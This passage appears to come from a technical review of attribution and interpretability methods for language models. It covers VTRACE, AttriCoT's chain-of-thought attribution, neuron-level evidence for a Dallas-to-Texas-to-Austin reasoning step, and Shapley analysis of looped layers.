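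In one photograph, the patch showing an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 by direct contribution, 51st by its strongest path and 2nd by all paths combined. Much of its effect passed through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge". In removal tests on six sets of visual questions, VTRACE ranked image patches and words more faithfully than seven other methods. On the MMStar questions, its deletion score was 0.180, compared with 0.204 for the next best method (lower is better).

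VTRACE adds up paths without recording which ones depend on each other. If a reasoning word depends on two earlier tokens together, VTRACE still assigns each token a separate contribution. It also drops negative contributions.

AttriCoT, the method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), has a similar limit. It divides the written reasoning into units and fits a linear equation for how each unit's log probability depends on the earlier units. By default, it does this by removing one unit at a time. On five data sets and four reasoning models, its scores were consistently more faithful than those of other methods. The first and last steps tended to be especially influential, and models also appeared to return to the prompt in the middle and late stages.

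The paper lists using linear equations and removing one step at a time as limitations. If step 4 follows only from steps 2 and 3 together, removing either one causes the full loss, so adding their scores predicts twice the true loss from removing both. If steps 2 and 3 repeat each other, both score zero. Interaction indices that treat the written steps as the parts could fix both problems.

The steps also affect performance. Meng and colleagues retested a model on questions it had failed despite answering both sub-questions correctly. Asking it to think step by step helped only partly, while giving it the sub-questions in sequence raised its average score, measured by overlap with the correct answer, from 7% to 40%.

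### Looking for the intermediate result inside the network

A model that answers immediately leaves no written steps to examine. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the unwritten steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One test question is about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The intermediate step is "Texas", which an analyst cannot mask because it is not in the prompt.

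They used gradients to find 257 neurons with a large effect on the output. They selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Dallas, one for Texas, one for saying a capital and one for saying "Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named a different state's capital.

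Evidence of this kind can favour a chain over a lookup. If the model linked "Dallas" and "capital" directly to "Austin", it would not need the Texas neurons, and suppressing them should not make it answer with another state's capital. Arora and colleagues chose the groups and the factors by hand for this one prompt, which leaves room for selective reporting. But they also adjusted a single neuron from the group for saying a capital on all 50 of their questions. For most questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, as if the model had stopped one step early.

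Berghaus, Zela and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Adaptive Looping*, applied game theory to their models' internal steps. The models choose among fixed answers and can run a middle block of layers several times. In one test, a story describes the relative positions of objects, and the model must combine several statements to work out where one object is relative to another. The researchers let the repeated block update only some of the tokens and measured how much accuracy improved.

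Updating only the question and story gave less than half of the full improvement, and updating only the answer options gave none. The joint term for these two groups therefore accounts for more than half of the improvement. A Shapley decomposition assigned about two thirds of the credit to the story, most of the rest to the options, and almost none to the distractor statements.

None of these scores shows the order of the steps, so Berghaus and colleagues changed the order directly. Updating the question and story for four passes and then the options for four worked as well as updating everything together. The model can therefore finish combining the statements before it compares the options. In a related task about objects that swap boxes, an object's final location became easier to read from the internal states with each pass. The tests of which tokens to update used one model from a single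 training run.

Experiments like these take a lot of work for each prompt, and interaction scores can help an analyst decide where to run them. In the HotpotQA example, SPEX narrowed 128 sentences to three that were jointly needed for the answer. An analyst could then change the names in those three sentences consistently, ask the intermediate questions separately, and search the written reasoning or the neurons for the step that connects the sentences. If the scores show no interaction, the analyst should first check whether the model can supply one of the facts without the prompt.
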